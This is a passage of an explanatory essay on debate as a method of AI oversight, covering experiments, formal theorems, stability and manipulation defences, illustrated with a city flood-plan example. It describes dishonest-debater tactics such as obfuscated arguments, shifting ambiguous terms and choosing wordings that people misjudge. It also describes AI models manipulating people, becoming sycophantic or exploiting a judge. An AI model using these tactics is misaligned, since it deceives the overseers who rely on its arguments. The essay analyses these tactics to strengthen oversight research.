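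The AI that proposed the solutions kept improving anyway. Kenton and colleagues argue that a critic doesn't need to be honest, because they discard it after training and keep only the AI that solves problems. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. Their argument makes sense when debate replaces the engineer during training, but it is less reassuring when the engineer reads the debate to decide about the levees.

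### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe how a team at OpenAI tried out rules of argument on people in the second half of 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most readers. For example, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water. When it melts, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? (It stays the same.)

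One person honestly defended the right answer, and another defended a wrong one by any means available. A non-expert judge then had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose an answer. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time so that honesty would have a clear, systematic advantage.

The early debates had few rules and didn't work reliably, even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, continue the story into 2020. The team kept finding problems, mostly tricks open to the dishonest debater, and changing the rules to deal with them:

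| Problem | Rule that answered it |
|---|---|
| The debater evades questions, pretends not to understand them, or repeats its strongest point | Debaters make short claims and objections. Each new round is about one disputed claim, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate |
| The debater frames the problem misleadingly, and the honest debater can only attack | Both make their own case at the same time, then both object to the other's |
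| Each claim is true, but together they suggest something false | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| An ambiguous phrase changes its meaning when challenged | The opponent can cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater |
| It is unclear whether a claim counts as "true" | The judge decides which of two answers is better |
| The debater exaggerates its confidence | Debaters state probabilities, and a scoring rule penalizes overconfidence |
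| The debater keeps returning to the same question | A debater has to pay part of its score to choose the next topic |

Ambiguity was especially hard to handle. Suppose the plan's defender argues that the pumping stations are protected from floods, and that protected stations keep pumping. If the opponent attacks the first claim, the defender says that "station" means the pumps, which are in a watertight room. If the opponent attacks the second, the defender says that "station" includes the generators. Each claim is defensible under one meaning, but neither meaning makes both true. The opponent could explain this, but Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't reliably work within the 250 characters a debater had.

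Cross-examination solves this by using a copy of the defender, saved just after it made the claims. The opponent asks the copy whether "station" includes the generators. The copy doesn't know which claim the opponent will attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it says yes, the opponent shows that the generators are in the basements. If it says no, the opponent shows that the pumps can't run without power. If its answers differ, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Developers can easily save a copy of an AI. For human debaters, the team proposed letting a teammate answer after reading only the earlier part of the debate.

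Replacing "true" with "better" changes what the 2018 instruction rewards. Philosophers have long argued about whether "the King of France is bald" is true or false when France has no king, and it is about as hard to say whether "the pumps are reliable" is true. A judge can avoid this problem by comparing two answers to the question "How often do the pumps fail?" But one answer can be better than another when both are wrong, so a win no longer implies that the winner told the truth. The judge also needs some idea of what the answer is for in order to decide which one is better.

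The scoring rule deals with a problem that appears when the judge only picks winners. Suppose a pump has a 98% chance of surviving a flood. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. In 98 floods out of 100 the pump survives, and the dishonest debater looks slightly more accurate. It would therefore win 98% of the debates. A standard remedy is to score each debater by

Score = ln(probability the debater gave to what happened)

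The dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on the honest one each time the pump survives and loses about 5.3 each time the pump fails. Over 100 floods, the dishonest debater gains 2 points and loses 10.6, so exaggerating no longer gives it an advantage.

Under the 2019 rules, judges were to assume that exactly one debater was honest. A debater caught lying lost, and judges could accept anything both debaters agreed on. Under this assumption, Demski's complaint that catching one side in a lie proves little about the other no longer applies. The assumption was correct in these experiments, but during training both AIs may be lying. Barnes and colleagues argue that it needn't be correct, because if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under this rule, honesty is still the best strategy. They hadn't resolved how the assumption would affect training before the AIs reach that strategy.

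### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

The rules in the table all help an honest debater who knows where the lie is. But Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can build what they call an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither side can locate.

A recipe from formal logic shows how. Suppose the dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim, F, that the new levees will hold. It picks another claim, A, that has about an even chance of being true, perhaps that the soil under the northern levee is mostly clay. It then asserts two things:

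1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these prove F. Since F is false, exactly one must be false, but nobody can tell which without knowing about the soil. The debater can defend each with two more claims chosen in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks ten of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

The honest debater may have excellent reasons to think the levees will fail, perhaps from data on thousands of similar rivers. It therefore knows that the argument contains an error, but it can only tell the judge that each claim is probably right and one of them is wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument with 1,024 steps. No long argument can win if the judge accepts this reply, but long false arguments win if the judge rejects it.

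Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, and mathematicians can prove that it has smaller factors without knowing what they are. A dishonest debater who denies this can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this kind. The physics arguments worried them more. They could apparently build an obfuscated argument for every puzzle they had studied, and saw no clear way to tell these from honest arguments. Length didn't separate the two either, since two honest arguments already had about 30 claims each when less than half written out.

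The new rules didn't help because neither debater knows where the error is. Narrowing the debate to one claim helps only if the honest debater can choose the false one. Cross-examination exposes a debater who changes its story, but the dishonest debater can answer every question consistently because it isn't knowingly hiding an error. Asking for probabilities lets the honest debater express its doubt, but a doubt of 1 in 1,024 about each claim will hardly affect a judge's decision.

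The honest debater could try to argue that the whole approach is suspicious. A physicist who has solved hundreds of such puzzles may sense that dividing the problem this way will lead to a mess. But that sense comes from experience, and debate is much better at testing reasoning that people can follow step by step.

Defenders of debate replied that the result may be due more to the puzzles than to debate. The puzzles are meant to be counterintuitive, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. The debaters also couldn't support their claims by making and checking predictions, which is how science settles many arguments. For example, an AI that claims to understand the river could predict its height next month. Developers also may not need debate to reveal everything an AI knows, as long as it reveals plans that would end in catastrophe.

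These are good reasons not to give up on debate, but a judge still wouldn't know what to do with the 1,024 claims. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges may be able to trust an argument only if random checks would expose a fatal problem, either because the argument is short or because only many errors would make it fail. They thought many important decisions couldn't be justified this way. Buhl and colleagues rely on a later form of debate that they believe avoids the problem if an additional mathematical assumption holds.

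### From a human judge to a trained one

In most training debates, the judge would be a reward model rather than a person. Irving and colleagues expected judging to be easier than debating, so this model wouldn't have to be as capable as the debaters. Developers could check its judgments by giving some of the same debates to people.

Buhl and colleagues also use a simulated human judge. Their argument depends on what they call "good human input", meaning that the human answers behind the simulation reliably reward correct answers to the questions the judge has to decide.

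The other option is to use an existing AI as the judge and put the rules in its prompt. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use each generation of AI to reward the next. A single attempt at a task can already run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far too many for a person to judge quickly. People would write the debate rules, audit the results and revise the rules.

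In their experiments, Kenton and colleagues told the AI judge to decide whether the final answer to a maths problem was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. This instruction is simple, but it drops the 2018 rule that one flaw is enough to lose. A judge who learns of a mistake may still have to solve the whole problem, because a flawed solution can end in the right answer.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests obtaining an AI judge by bootstrapping, in which the previous, already aligned AI judges the new one. But developers need some reason to believe that the previous AI is aligned. If it learned from an even earlier AI, they need a reason to believe that one was aligned too, and so on back to a model that learned from people.

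One critic of this proposal replied that no existing model is fully aligned, and that each generation would be at most as well aligned as its predecessor, and probably less. If each judge kept 98% of its predecessor's correct verdicts and fixed none of its mistakes, about 82% of the original correct verdicts would remain after ten generations. A defender answered that alignment could also improve, because a more capable model may be better at finding situations in which it would behave badly, and developers can use those situations to train its successor. Both outcomes seem possible, depending on whether anyone finds and corrects the mistakes.

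Developers could shorten the chain by using their most capable model as the judge. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* leans towards this, since researchers at AI companies seem to think their recent models are no less aligned than older ones. The developers would fine-tune the judge on human verdicts. They could then be confident in it only for debates that end in small questions people can judge well, and would have to hope it handled other debates sensibly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that hard enough training will expose flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the process prevents it. They think debate can do this, though the critics they trained also learned to exploit the judge.

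The city could ask its engineers to judge one debate in every hundred and compare their verdicts with the model's. The engineers would notice if the model started to favour long speeches or capital letters, but not if they and the model made the same mistake, such as overlooking the village downstream.

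## What the formal results on debate prove and assume

The OpenAI team found its rules by trial and error, so a debater might still find a trick nobody had tried. A mathematical proof can cover every possible trick. But a proof applies to a simplified judge and simplified debaters, so the city would need to know how closely these resemble an engineer and two AIs.

### Problems a judge can solve, check or referee

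Complexity theory studies how much work a problem takes as it gets larger. The work grows polynomially if it rises like a fixed power of the problem's size, so that doubling the problem might make it eight times harder. It grows exponentially if, say, every extra item doubles the work, which soon defeats any computer. The theory sorts problems into classes, and three of them matter for debate:

- **P** contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as adding up the cost of the flood plan.
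- **NP** contains problems for which someone can check a "yes" in polynomial time after seeing evidence for it. Can a repair crew visit all 40 pumping stations by driving less than 100 kilometres? There are far too many routes to try, but anyone can add up the distances on a route that an AI proposes.
- **PSPACE** contains problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can always win a certain board game with a limited number of moves.

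If both players of the board game are perfect, the winner of a single game is the player who can force a win. The engineer can then identify that player just by knowing the rules and reading the final score. Without perfect players, one winning sequence of moves wouldn't be enough, because the loser might have played badly.

Irving and colleagues treat a debate as a game of this kind. In the table below, q is the question, each x is a statement by the AI arguing for "yes", and each y is a reply by its opponent. H is the judge, who outputs 1 for "yes".

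| What the judge does | When the answer is "yes" | Class | Similar training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | H(q) = 1 | P | Imitating a person's answers |
| Checks one piece of evidence | Some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP | Rewarding answers a person approves of |
| Hears one statement and one reply | Some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | One level above NP | A game with two moves |
| Hears a long debate | Some x₁ exists such that, for every y₁, some x₂ exists such that, for every y₂, and so on, H = 1 | PSPACE | A long game |

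"AI Safety via Debate" proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. The proof is short because a textbook theorem already shows that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula that alternates between "there exists" and "for all", and the two debaters can take turns choosing the values.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2⁶⁰, which is about a billion billion. The AIs can keep halving the range, as they could with the plan's list of 1,024 costs. Each time, the opponent picks a half where the first AI has miscounted the primes, and after 60 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, then test whether that last number is prime.

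This works only if the opponent can tell which half is wrong, and it may have to count the primes itself to find out. The theorem assumes it can, because both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy, and don't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. Krueger was relatively comfortable trusting idealised versions of the first two training methods in the table, but less comfortable trusting debate.

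Computing power may also be the wrong thing to compare. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of very hard computational problems. An AI that seems to do so has probably learned something about the cases that occur in the real world. Such knowledge comes from experience, like the physicist's sense that an argument will lead to a mess, so debate is poorly suited to testing it.

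### Why theorists want an opponent

A famous theorem shows that a judge can settle any PSPACE problem by questioning one powerful but untrustworthy AI. The proof needs an exact mathematical description of the whole computation, and nobody can write the engineer's judgement as a formula, so debate adds a second AI.

Theorists therefore model human judgement as an oracle. The debaters and the judge can ask it short questions and get answers, but they can't see how it produces them. The theorem about a single AI no longer holds in general once a computation uses an oracle. As Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate*, if changing any one of the human answers would change the verdict, a judge with no opposing AI to point out mistakes would have to check every answer.

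An opposing debater can tell the judge where to look. The 2018 argument still works when the computation includes an oracle, and this is the main theoretical reason for having two debaters.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) drops the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its model, the reference process is a list of instructions, some of which require asking a person a question. If carrying out the list takes T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of computation, and it can win even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

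The simplest version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose the city's procedure for reviewing the flood plan has 10,000 steps. The defender writes out the result of every step. The challenger points to one that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one, asking a person if necessary. If the defender's final verdict is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest challenger can find it by carrying out the procedure too. The judge needs at most one human answer, however long the procedure is.

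Real people disagree with one another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have a version in which the oracle's answer is random, as if the judge had put the question to a randomly chosen person. It works as follows:

1. At each step, the defender reports the probability of a "yes". If the step is a question about whether a soil survey is adequate, and three engineers in four would say it is, the defender should report 0.75.
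2. Each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.35 and 0.90 give 0.25.
3. If the result is no larger than the reported probability, they record a "yes" and continue. Here 0.25 is below 0.75, so the survey counts as adequate.
4. The challenger may stop the debate at any step and dispute the probability. The judge then asks many people the question from that step. The defender loses if its number was too far from the share who said "yes", and otherwise wins.
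5. If the challenger never stops the debate, the last recorded answer is the verdict.

Neither debater can choose convenient answers, because the sum of their numbers is random as long as one of them picks honestly. A defender can cheat only by misreporting a probability, which the challenger can dispute.

Small misreports could still add up over thousands of steps, so the theorem limits how sensitive the process may be to changes in the human answers. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final verdict must shift by less than K times that amount. If the process consists of polling one random resident and adopting the answer, K is about 1. K is huge if the verdict depends on whether the number of residents who favour levees is odd or even, because one changed answer reverses the result.

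### What "efficient" means

K also determines how many people the judge has to ask about a disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set

d = 150 × K, rounded up

Number of answers = 192 × d² × ln 100

With K = 1, d is 150, and the judge needs about 19.9 million human answers to one question (192 × 22,500 × 4.605). That many answers let the judge tell whether the defender's probability was off by more than 1/600. If each answer took a minute, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 166 years to give them all.

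The theorem also only guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. The usual remedy is to repeat the debate and go with the majority. It would take about 130 repetitions to be 99% sure that the honest side wins the majority. That would require some 2.6 billion human answers if every debate ended in a dispute.

These numbers come from a proof designed to be simple rather than efficient. The researchers also wrote a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, which has different constants, and they advise trusting the Lean constants in case of doubt. The 19.9 million figure is therefore not a reliable measure of what a debate would require.

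But the example does show that "efficient" here means the number of human answers doesn't grow with the length of the reference process, though that number may be enormous. People carrying out the city's 10,000-step review once would need to give at most 10,000 answers, while with these constants the debate could take 19.9 million, about 2,000 times as many. A thousand years of thought, divided into one-minute steps, has about 526 million steps, so the debate would save about 96% of the human work. For a million years of thought, the judge would still need to give 19.9 million answers.

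All of this assumes that K stays at 1, which seems optimistic for a long deliberation in which each thought depends on earlier ones. The number of answers grows with the square of K. If the process takes a majority vote among 101 random residents who are almost evenly split, K is about 8, and a single dispute takes about 1.3 billion answers, while the vote itself takes only 101. In general, debate saves human work only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps.

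The honest debater also has a lot of work to do. In the proof, it estimates each probability by predicting human answers about 60 million times per step in a 10,000-step process. An AI that already had a good sense of what people think could skip most of this work. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overstate what AI systems can do, because it assumes they can predict human judgement very accurately on any question.

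The biggest restriction of these results is that somebody has to write out all the steps. For a software project, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The attraction of debate was that two AIs could go straight to the point in dispute, such as the generators on page 412, without anyone having to write out everything else.

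### Betting on where the error is

Debates that go straight to the disputed point are open to obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither side can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. At the end, a person judges the last claim, and the prover gains or loses points according to how far off the estimator was. The prover also earns smaller rewards along the way for catching the estimator in an inconsistency.

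Suppose the prover falsely says that the new levees will hold, and splits this into ten claims, exactly one of which is false. The estimator can tell from other rivers that the levees will fail, but not which claim is wrong. It can now say that the levees won't hold and that each of the ten claims is 90% likely to be true. The prover picks one claim and splits it into ten more. The estimator gives each of those a 99% probability of being true, and each claim in the next round 99.9%.

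There are now a thousand possible end points, one of them false, and the prover doesn't know which one. If the prover says that 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.001 points in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 points in the remaining case. The gains and the loss cancel exactly, so the prover gets nothing for its obfuscation. The reply "one of these is wrong, but I don't know which" therefore wins here, although it was a weak reply to a dishonest argument in ordinary debate.

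For any strategy the prover might adopt, the theorem guarantees that some estimator can ensure the prover gains almost nothing, on average, from false answers, without using much more computation than the prover. The proof starts with an estimator that treats all answers as equally likely, then corrects any pattern in its errors that the prover could exploit. A limited number of corrections is enough. Nobody could build an estimator this way, because each correction requires knowing the truth. So the theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but developers have to hope that training will find it. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims in each split. With ten claims, as in the example, this factor is about a billion, so the splits have to be small.

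### Arguments that depend on every part

The estimator's new power creates a problem for honest provers. Suppose the city stays dry only if all ten of its pumps work, and all ten will work. A dishonest estimator can claim that the city will flood because exactly one pump will fail, and give each pump a 90% chance of working. The honest prover can show that one of these estimates is too low, but only by 10 percentage points. With a thousand pumps, the error would be a tenth of a point, and the true argument would look just like an obfuscated one.

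If the city needs only seven of the ten pumps, the estimator has to predict at least four failures to predict a flood, so the chances of working it gives the pumps must average no more than 60%. The prover can then pick a pump whose probability is off by at least 40 points and earn a much larger reward.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small errors about its parts can't cause a large error about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. If the city needs all ten pumps, ρ is 10. If it needs only seven, at least four pumps must fail before it has too few, so ρ is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5.

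An honest prover can win with a stable argument if it can also answer every smaller question that comes up. If the only available argument is unstable, the prover loses even when it is right, which is safer than winning when it is wrong. But the claim "this plan contains no fatal flaw" is unstable because it depends on every page, and it is close to what the city most wants to know. Engineers can sometimes fix this by changing the plan. For example, three spare pumps protect the city from broken pumps and also make the plan easier to defend in a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a computer to check mathematical proofs, which nearly always depend on every step, and leaving debate for less exact claims.

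The original version of the paper defined stability differently, and under that definition the main theorem was wrong. Three researchers who are now among its authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. Buhl and colleagues had meanwhile built their safety case around this form of debate.

### The best possible debate about a black box

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replaced the estimator's bets with a simpler rule. The defender splits a claim into parts and says which are true. The opponent can win immediately by showing that the argument is too unstable. Otherwise, the opponent picks a part at random, with probabilities given by a formula, so it doesn't need any idea where the error is. The debate then continues on that part.

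Suppose the city will trust the river model if most of 99 published studies support it, and the defender says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so an opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If the defender had claimed only 50 supporting studies, a single error could overturn the majority, and the opponent could object that the argument was too unstable.

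Suppose each study rests on 99 further pieces of evidence in the same way, and so on for five levels. At the bottom there are about 9.5 billion claims. A random path down has at least a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of ending at an error. The city could be 99% sure of catching a false conclusion after about 4,700 debates, each ending with one human answer. The 4,700 figure assumes the human answers are correct, so it isn't directly comparable with the 19.9 million, but it shows how much a stable argument can help.

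The new rule also has better guarantees, because it makes honesty the best strategy on each question, whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, and the result holds only on average over many questions.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol of this general type can do much better. With d levels and a stability of ρ, the opponent and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ human answers, including any that the opponent predicts for itself. The only ways to avoid this limit are to find more stable arguments or to stop treating human judgement as a black box. The researchers think it implausible that the classical methods could open the black box, because using them would mean more or less reading the code that implements a person's judgement.

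Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able AIs, one of which is truthful. They show that a single AI is enough if the verdict is stable, meaning that it would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers changed. The AI commits to its list of questions and answers by sending short checksums, and the judge then checks some of the answers at random. If errors in 1% of the answers would not change the verdict, the judge needs to check on the order of 100. The researchers think this robustness is natural when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes anyway, and suggest creating it by rephrasing questions or asking several people.

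### Debaters who have to learn the judge

The theorems so far compare finished strategies. Lechner and colleagues study how many wrong answers debaters give during training, while they are still learning what will convince the judge. The debaters see the judge's verdict after each debate but never the right answer.

One result concerns how to reward the opponent. An opponent facing an argument that nobody can refute will lose whatever it says, so if developers measure opponents only by their worst possible record, every strategy looks equally good, including one that always helps the other side win. In a small example, such an opponent leaves the AI wrong on at least a quarter of questions on average, however long training lasts. If developers instead ignore losses that the opponent couldn't have avoided, the expected total number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

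In another example, opposing debaters can be wrong half the time even with this better measure, while debaters who cooperate to learn the answers make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues conclude that cooperation deserves more attention. However, they constructed these examples to make a point, and they assume that the cooperating debaters want to find the truth. The city would have much less to worry about if its AI already wanted that.

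Their most worrying result is that a judge's mistakes can cause many more mistakes by the debaters. Suppose debaters would make at most 20 mistakes while learning from a perfect judge, and the actual judge gets 50 debates wrong. In ordinary machine learning, 50 wrong labels cause roughly 50 extra mistakes, plus smaller terms. In learning from debate, the number of extra mistakes can be proportional to 50 × 20 = 1,000, even when the debaters cooperate. This is a worst case, but it means a judge who is right 99% of the time doesn't guarantee an AI that is right nearly as often.

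### A person who may carry out a check wrongly

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human error in a simpler setting, where a person questions one AI. The person runs a series of checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim. A score starts at 1 and rises with every check the claim passes. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches a threshold and rejects it as soon as it fails a check.

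Suppose a false claim would fail at least one random check in four, and the person carries out 99% of checks correctly. The chance that a false claim passes a check is then at most

1 − 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.7525

Each pass multiplies the score by 1 ÷ 0.7525, or about 1.33. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, the threshold must be 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, which takes 11 passes to reach. If the AI answers properly, a true claim passes all 11 checks at least 0.99¹¹ ≈ 90% of the time. But if the person carries out only 90% of checks correctly, it takes 12 passes, and the guarantee for a true claim falls to 28%. More checks reduce the risk of accepting a false claim but increase the risk of rejecting a true one by accident.

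Stability also matters for this method. If a false argument has one bad step in 1,000, the method needs about 3,000 random checks at 99% reliability, so reading every step would be quicker.

The 99% accuracy also has to hold no matter what the AI says. A person who compares two heights correctly 99% of the time when the drawings are clear might do much worse when an AI has chosen which drawings to show and how to describe them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* leaves each user of the method to justify the number.

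### What the theorems take for granted

The results make different demands on the argument and on the people who answer questions:

| Result | What the argument must be like | How people answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 theorem | Any problem in PSPACE | By a fixed rule |
| Doubly-efficient debate | All steps written out | By a fixed rule, or at random if K is small |
| Prover-estimator debate | Stable, with few parts in each split | By a fixed rule |
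| *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* | Stable | By a fixed rule |
| Chen and colleagues' main result | Unchanged by a small fraction of wrong answers | By a fixed rule |
| *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* | Checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim | With slips at a limited rate |

If the city wants to use a debate theorem to show that its procedure is safe, it has to believe three things that the theorem doesn't prove:

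- The deliberation splits into short questions that people can answer.
- People answer those questions correctly often enough.
- Training produces debaters who play close to the best available strategy.

The last of these is partly testable, because developers using prover-estimator debate can check the prover's average score. If the theorem's conditions hold and the score is high enough, the prover must be answering nearly all questions correctly. But this inference also requires training to have produced a strong estimator, since a prover can score well against a weak one even when its answers are wrong.

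### Thoughts that don't split

It was Wei Dai who doubted, in the comments on Armstrong's 2018 post, that an AI could learn to imitate even one step of a person's philosophical thinking. Dai's example was a deliberation that no debate or similar procedure could reproduce. Suppose the engineer's brain contains a secret number, S, and a rule, H, that works like a cryptographic hash function, scrambling whatever goes in. Each time the engineer considers a question, the brain does this:

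(new S, answer) = H(old S, question)

The engineer can report the answers but can't see S or H. The task is then to find the last answer after a million repetitions in which each answer becomes the next question.

The engineer can reach the answer by thinking, but a debate can't, because nobody can write out the steps without knowing S, the secret number in the engineer's head. A colleague can't check step 500,000 for the same reason. The theorems assume that a question has the same answer, or the same probability of each answer, no matter who asked what before, so they don't describe a mind that changes as it thinks.

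In Dai's comparison, H stands for philosophical deliberation and S for the hidden information it uses and changes. Dai thought the argument would apply even if the faster procedure had unlimited time.

This is probably too pessimistic as a description of human thought. Designers deliberately make hash functions unpredictable, and nothing similar seems to be true of brains. Philosophers also write down their reasons, and readers who don't share their mental states often follow the argument and sometimes accept it. But some of what changes a person's mind never gets written down. An engineer might study the maps for months and gradually come to feel that the lowest streets are worth saving, without being able to say which thought changed their mind. So it is reasonable to expect the theorems to apply to how high the generators should be, but much less clear that they apply to how much the city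 should care about the wild river.

Even when the questions do split, someone has to decide how to combine the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other. If 40 of the 66 studies that support the river model used the same faulty gauge, they shouldn't count as 40 independent pieces of evidence. The theorems assume that everyone has already accepted a rule for combining answers, such as "go with the majority", and don't test whether the rule is good.

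### When people share a mistake

Asking more people helps only when they make different mistakes. Suppose 70% of engineers believe that a city that has just had a 1-in-200-year flood is safe from another for decades. With 19.9 million answers, the judge can measure that percentage very precisely, but the belief will still be false. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors like this when people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

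In doubly-efficient debate, even a debater who knows the truth about floods has to answer according to people's mistaken belief. The rules require debaters to report the probability that people would say "yes", which is 0.7 here, and a debater who reports a lower number because the belief is false will lose. The theorem guarantees that debaters report honestly what people think, which matches the truth about the river only when people are right.

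In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for ways around this problem. M is the full, slow reference process, and H is the human oracle, which gives a probability distribution over answers to each question. Irving requires that "M(H) is safe", meaning that the process would give a safe result if someone ran all of it with real human answers. M must therefore be designed to ask enough people to correct for random disagreement, and to give a safe result even when people are systematically wrong about some questions.

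Part of that burden could move to the debate if researchers found rules that tolerate certain kinds of shared error. They would still need to set ε, the amount of error to allow for, and Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone would choose it. Nobody has a list of the mistakes that everyone makes. The city could look for some of them by asking questions with known answers, but people may be most likely to share a mistake where nobody knows the answer. For example, people who judge AI safety research might all be too hopeful that a new method will work.

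A limit on the number of errors also isn't enough if an AI can choose which questions people answer. Suppose people are wrong about only one question in a thousand. If the prover writes the claims that people finally judge, it can search for wordings that people will judge wrongly. The theorems treat each wording as a separate question with its own human answer, so this breaks no rule of the debate, though an engineer who had seen how the AI chose the words might well call it manipulation.

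## Limiting manipulation without having to recognise it

An AI that wants engineers to misjudge a river model usually has to search for a description that will mislead them. Most descriptions don't push the reader towards any particular mistake, so one that reliably does is unlikely to turn up by accident. Christiano and colleagues use this observation in a defence meant to limit subtle manipulation without anyone having to recognise it. The defence is part of their chain of delegates, in which people hand a decision to future selves they trust.

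Christiano and colleagues only hope to get honest answers to plain questions, so they don't expect to solve the problem by asking the AI whether it is manipulating someone. Suppose Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris" because a tiny machine in his brain produced the answer. An honest AI mustn't claim that he remembered it from school. But if Alice asks for a random number and the machine makes Bob say "7", they would accept "it was random" as an explanation, because people have no better account of why anyone says 7. A manipulator could exploit this, because the effects of a clever plan look like chance to someone who can't follow it.

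### One advertisement in a thousand

The main example is a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. The viewer can look back over those five years of thinking and find nothing wrong.

Suppose the viewer could have watched any of 1,000 advertisements that all look equally acceptable beforehand, and only this one has the effect. An AI is comparing an ordinary future with one full of paperclips. The viewers might score the two futures out of 100 like this:

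| Who judges | Ordinary future | Paperclip future |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 999 other viewers | 70 | 10 |
| The viewer who loves paperclips | 0 | 100 |
| Average of all 1,000 | 69.93 | 10.09 |

If the person living in each future judges it, the ordinary future gets 70 and the paperclip future gets 100, so the AI should show the advertisement. If the AI averages over all 1,000 viewers, the ordinary future wins easily. Nobody has to know how the advertisement works, or even that it is manipulative. With these scores, the paperclip future would win only if more than 375 of the 1,000 advertisements created paperclip lovers.

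The method relies on manipulation being rare unless something selects for it. An advertisement picked at random would persuade the viewer one time in 1,000, but a marketer who chooses the advertisement can do it every time. The selection needn't be deliberate. Training on users' approval probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, though nobody planned it.

The premise seems right for things that nobody has optimized, but much of what people read has already been selected for its effect. If a levee contractor wrote 1,000 summaries of the flood plan, most of them would probably favour levees, and averaging their readers' judgements would preserve the contractor's influence. The pool therefore has to include summaries that nobody chose for their effect.

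Averaging can also discard a rare good influence. Suppose only one summary in 1,000 mentions the village downstream, and the engineer who reads it turns against the levees. The other 999 engineers outvote this one. Someone who knew about the omission could insist on the fuller summary, and the 1,000 summaries would no longer be equally acceptable. But people can't ask in advance for an idea that hasn't occurred to them. The method avoids Armstrong's problem of telling explanation from manipulation by treating any unusual influence as suspect, which is cautious but will sometimes be wrong.

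### Letting people in one future judge another

The AI might also manipulate people to save itself work. It chooses plans by predicting how happy future people will be with the results. Gaining money and influence for them in a competitive economy is hard, and it might be much easier to change them so that they are happy with anything.

Christiano and colleagues would separate the people who judge a future from the people who live in it. Suppose the AI can either protect the city from floods or neglect the levees and make the residents very easy to please. Residents of the protected city would give their own future 80 points and the neglected one 20. The easily pleased residents would give both futures 95. If residents judge their own future, the neglected city scores higher, 95 to 80. If they judge each other's, the protected city gets 95 and the neglected one gets 20, so the AI gains nothing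 by lowering people's standards.

The judges can question today's AI about the other future, as in the chain of delegates. But this rule also needs the averaging, because swapping judges doesn't help if the same manipulation happens in both futures. For example, if every possible resident has watched the paperclip advertisement, a judge from another future will love paperclips too.

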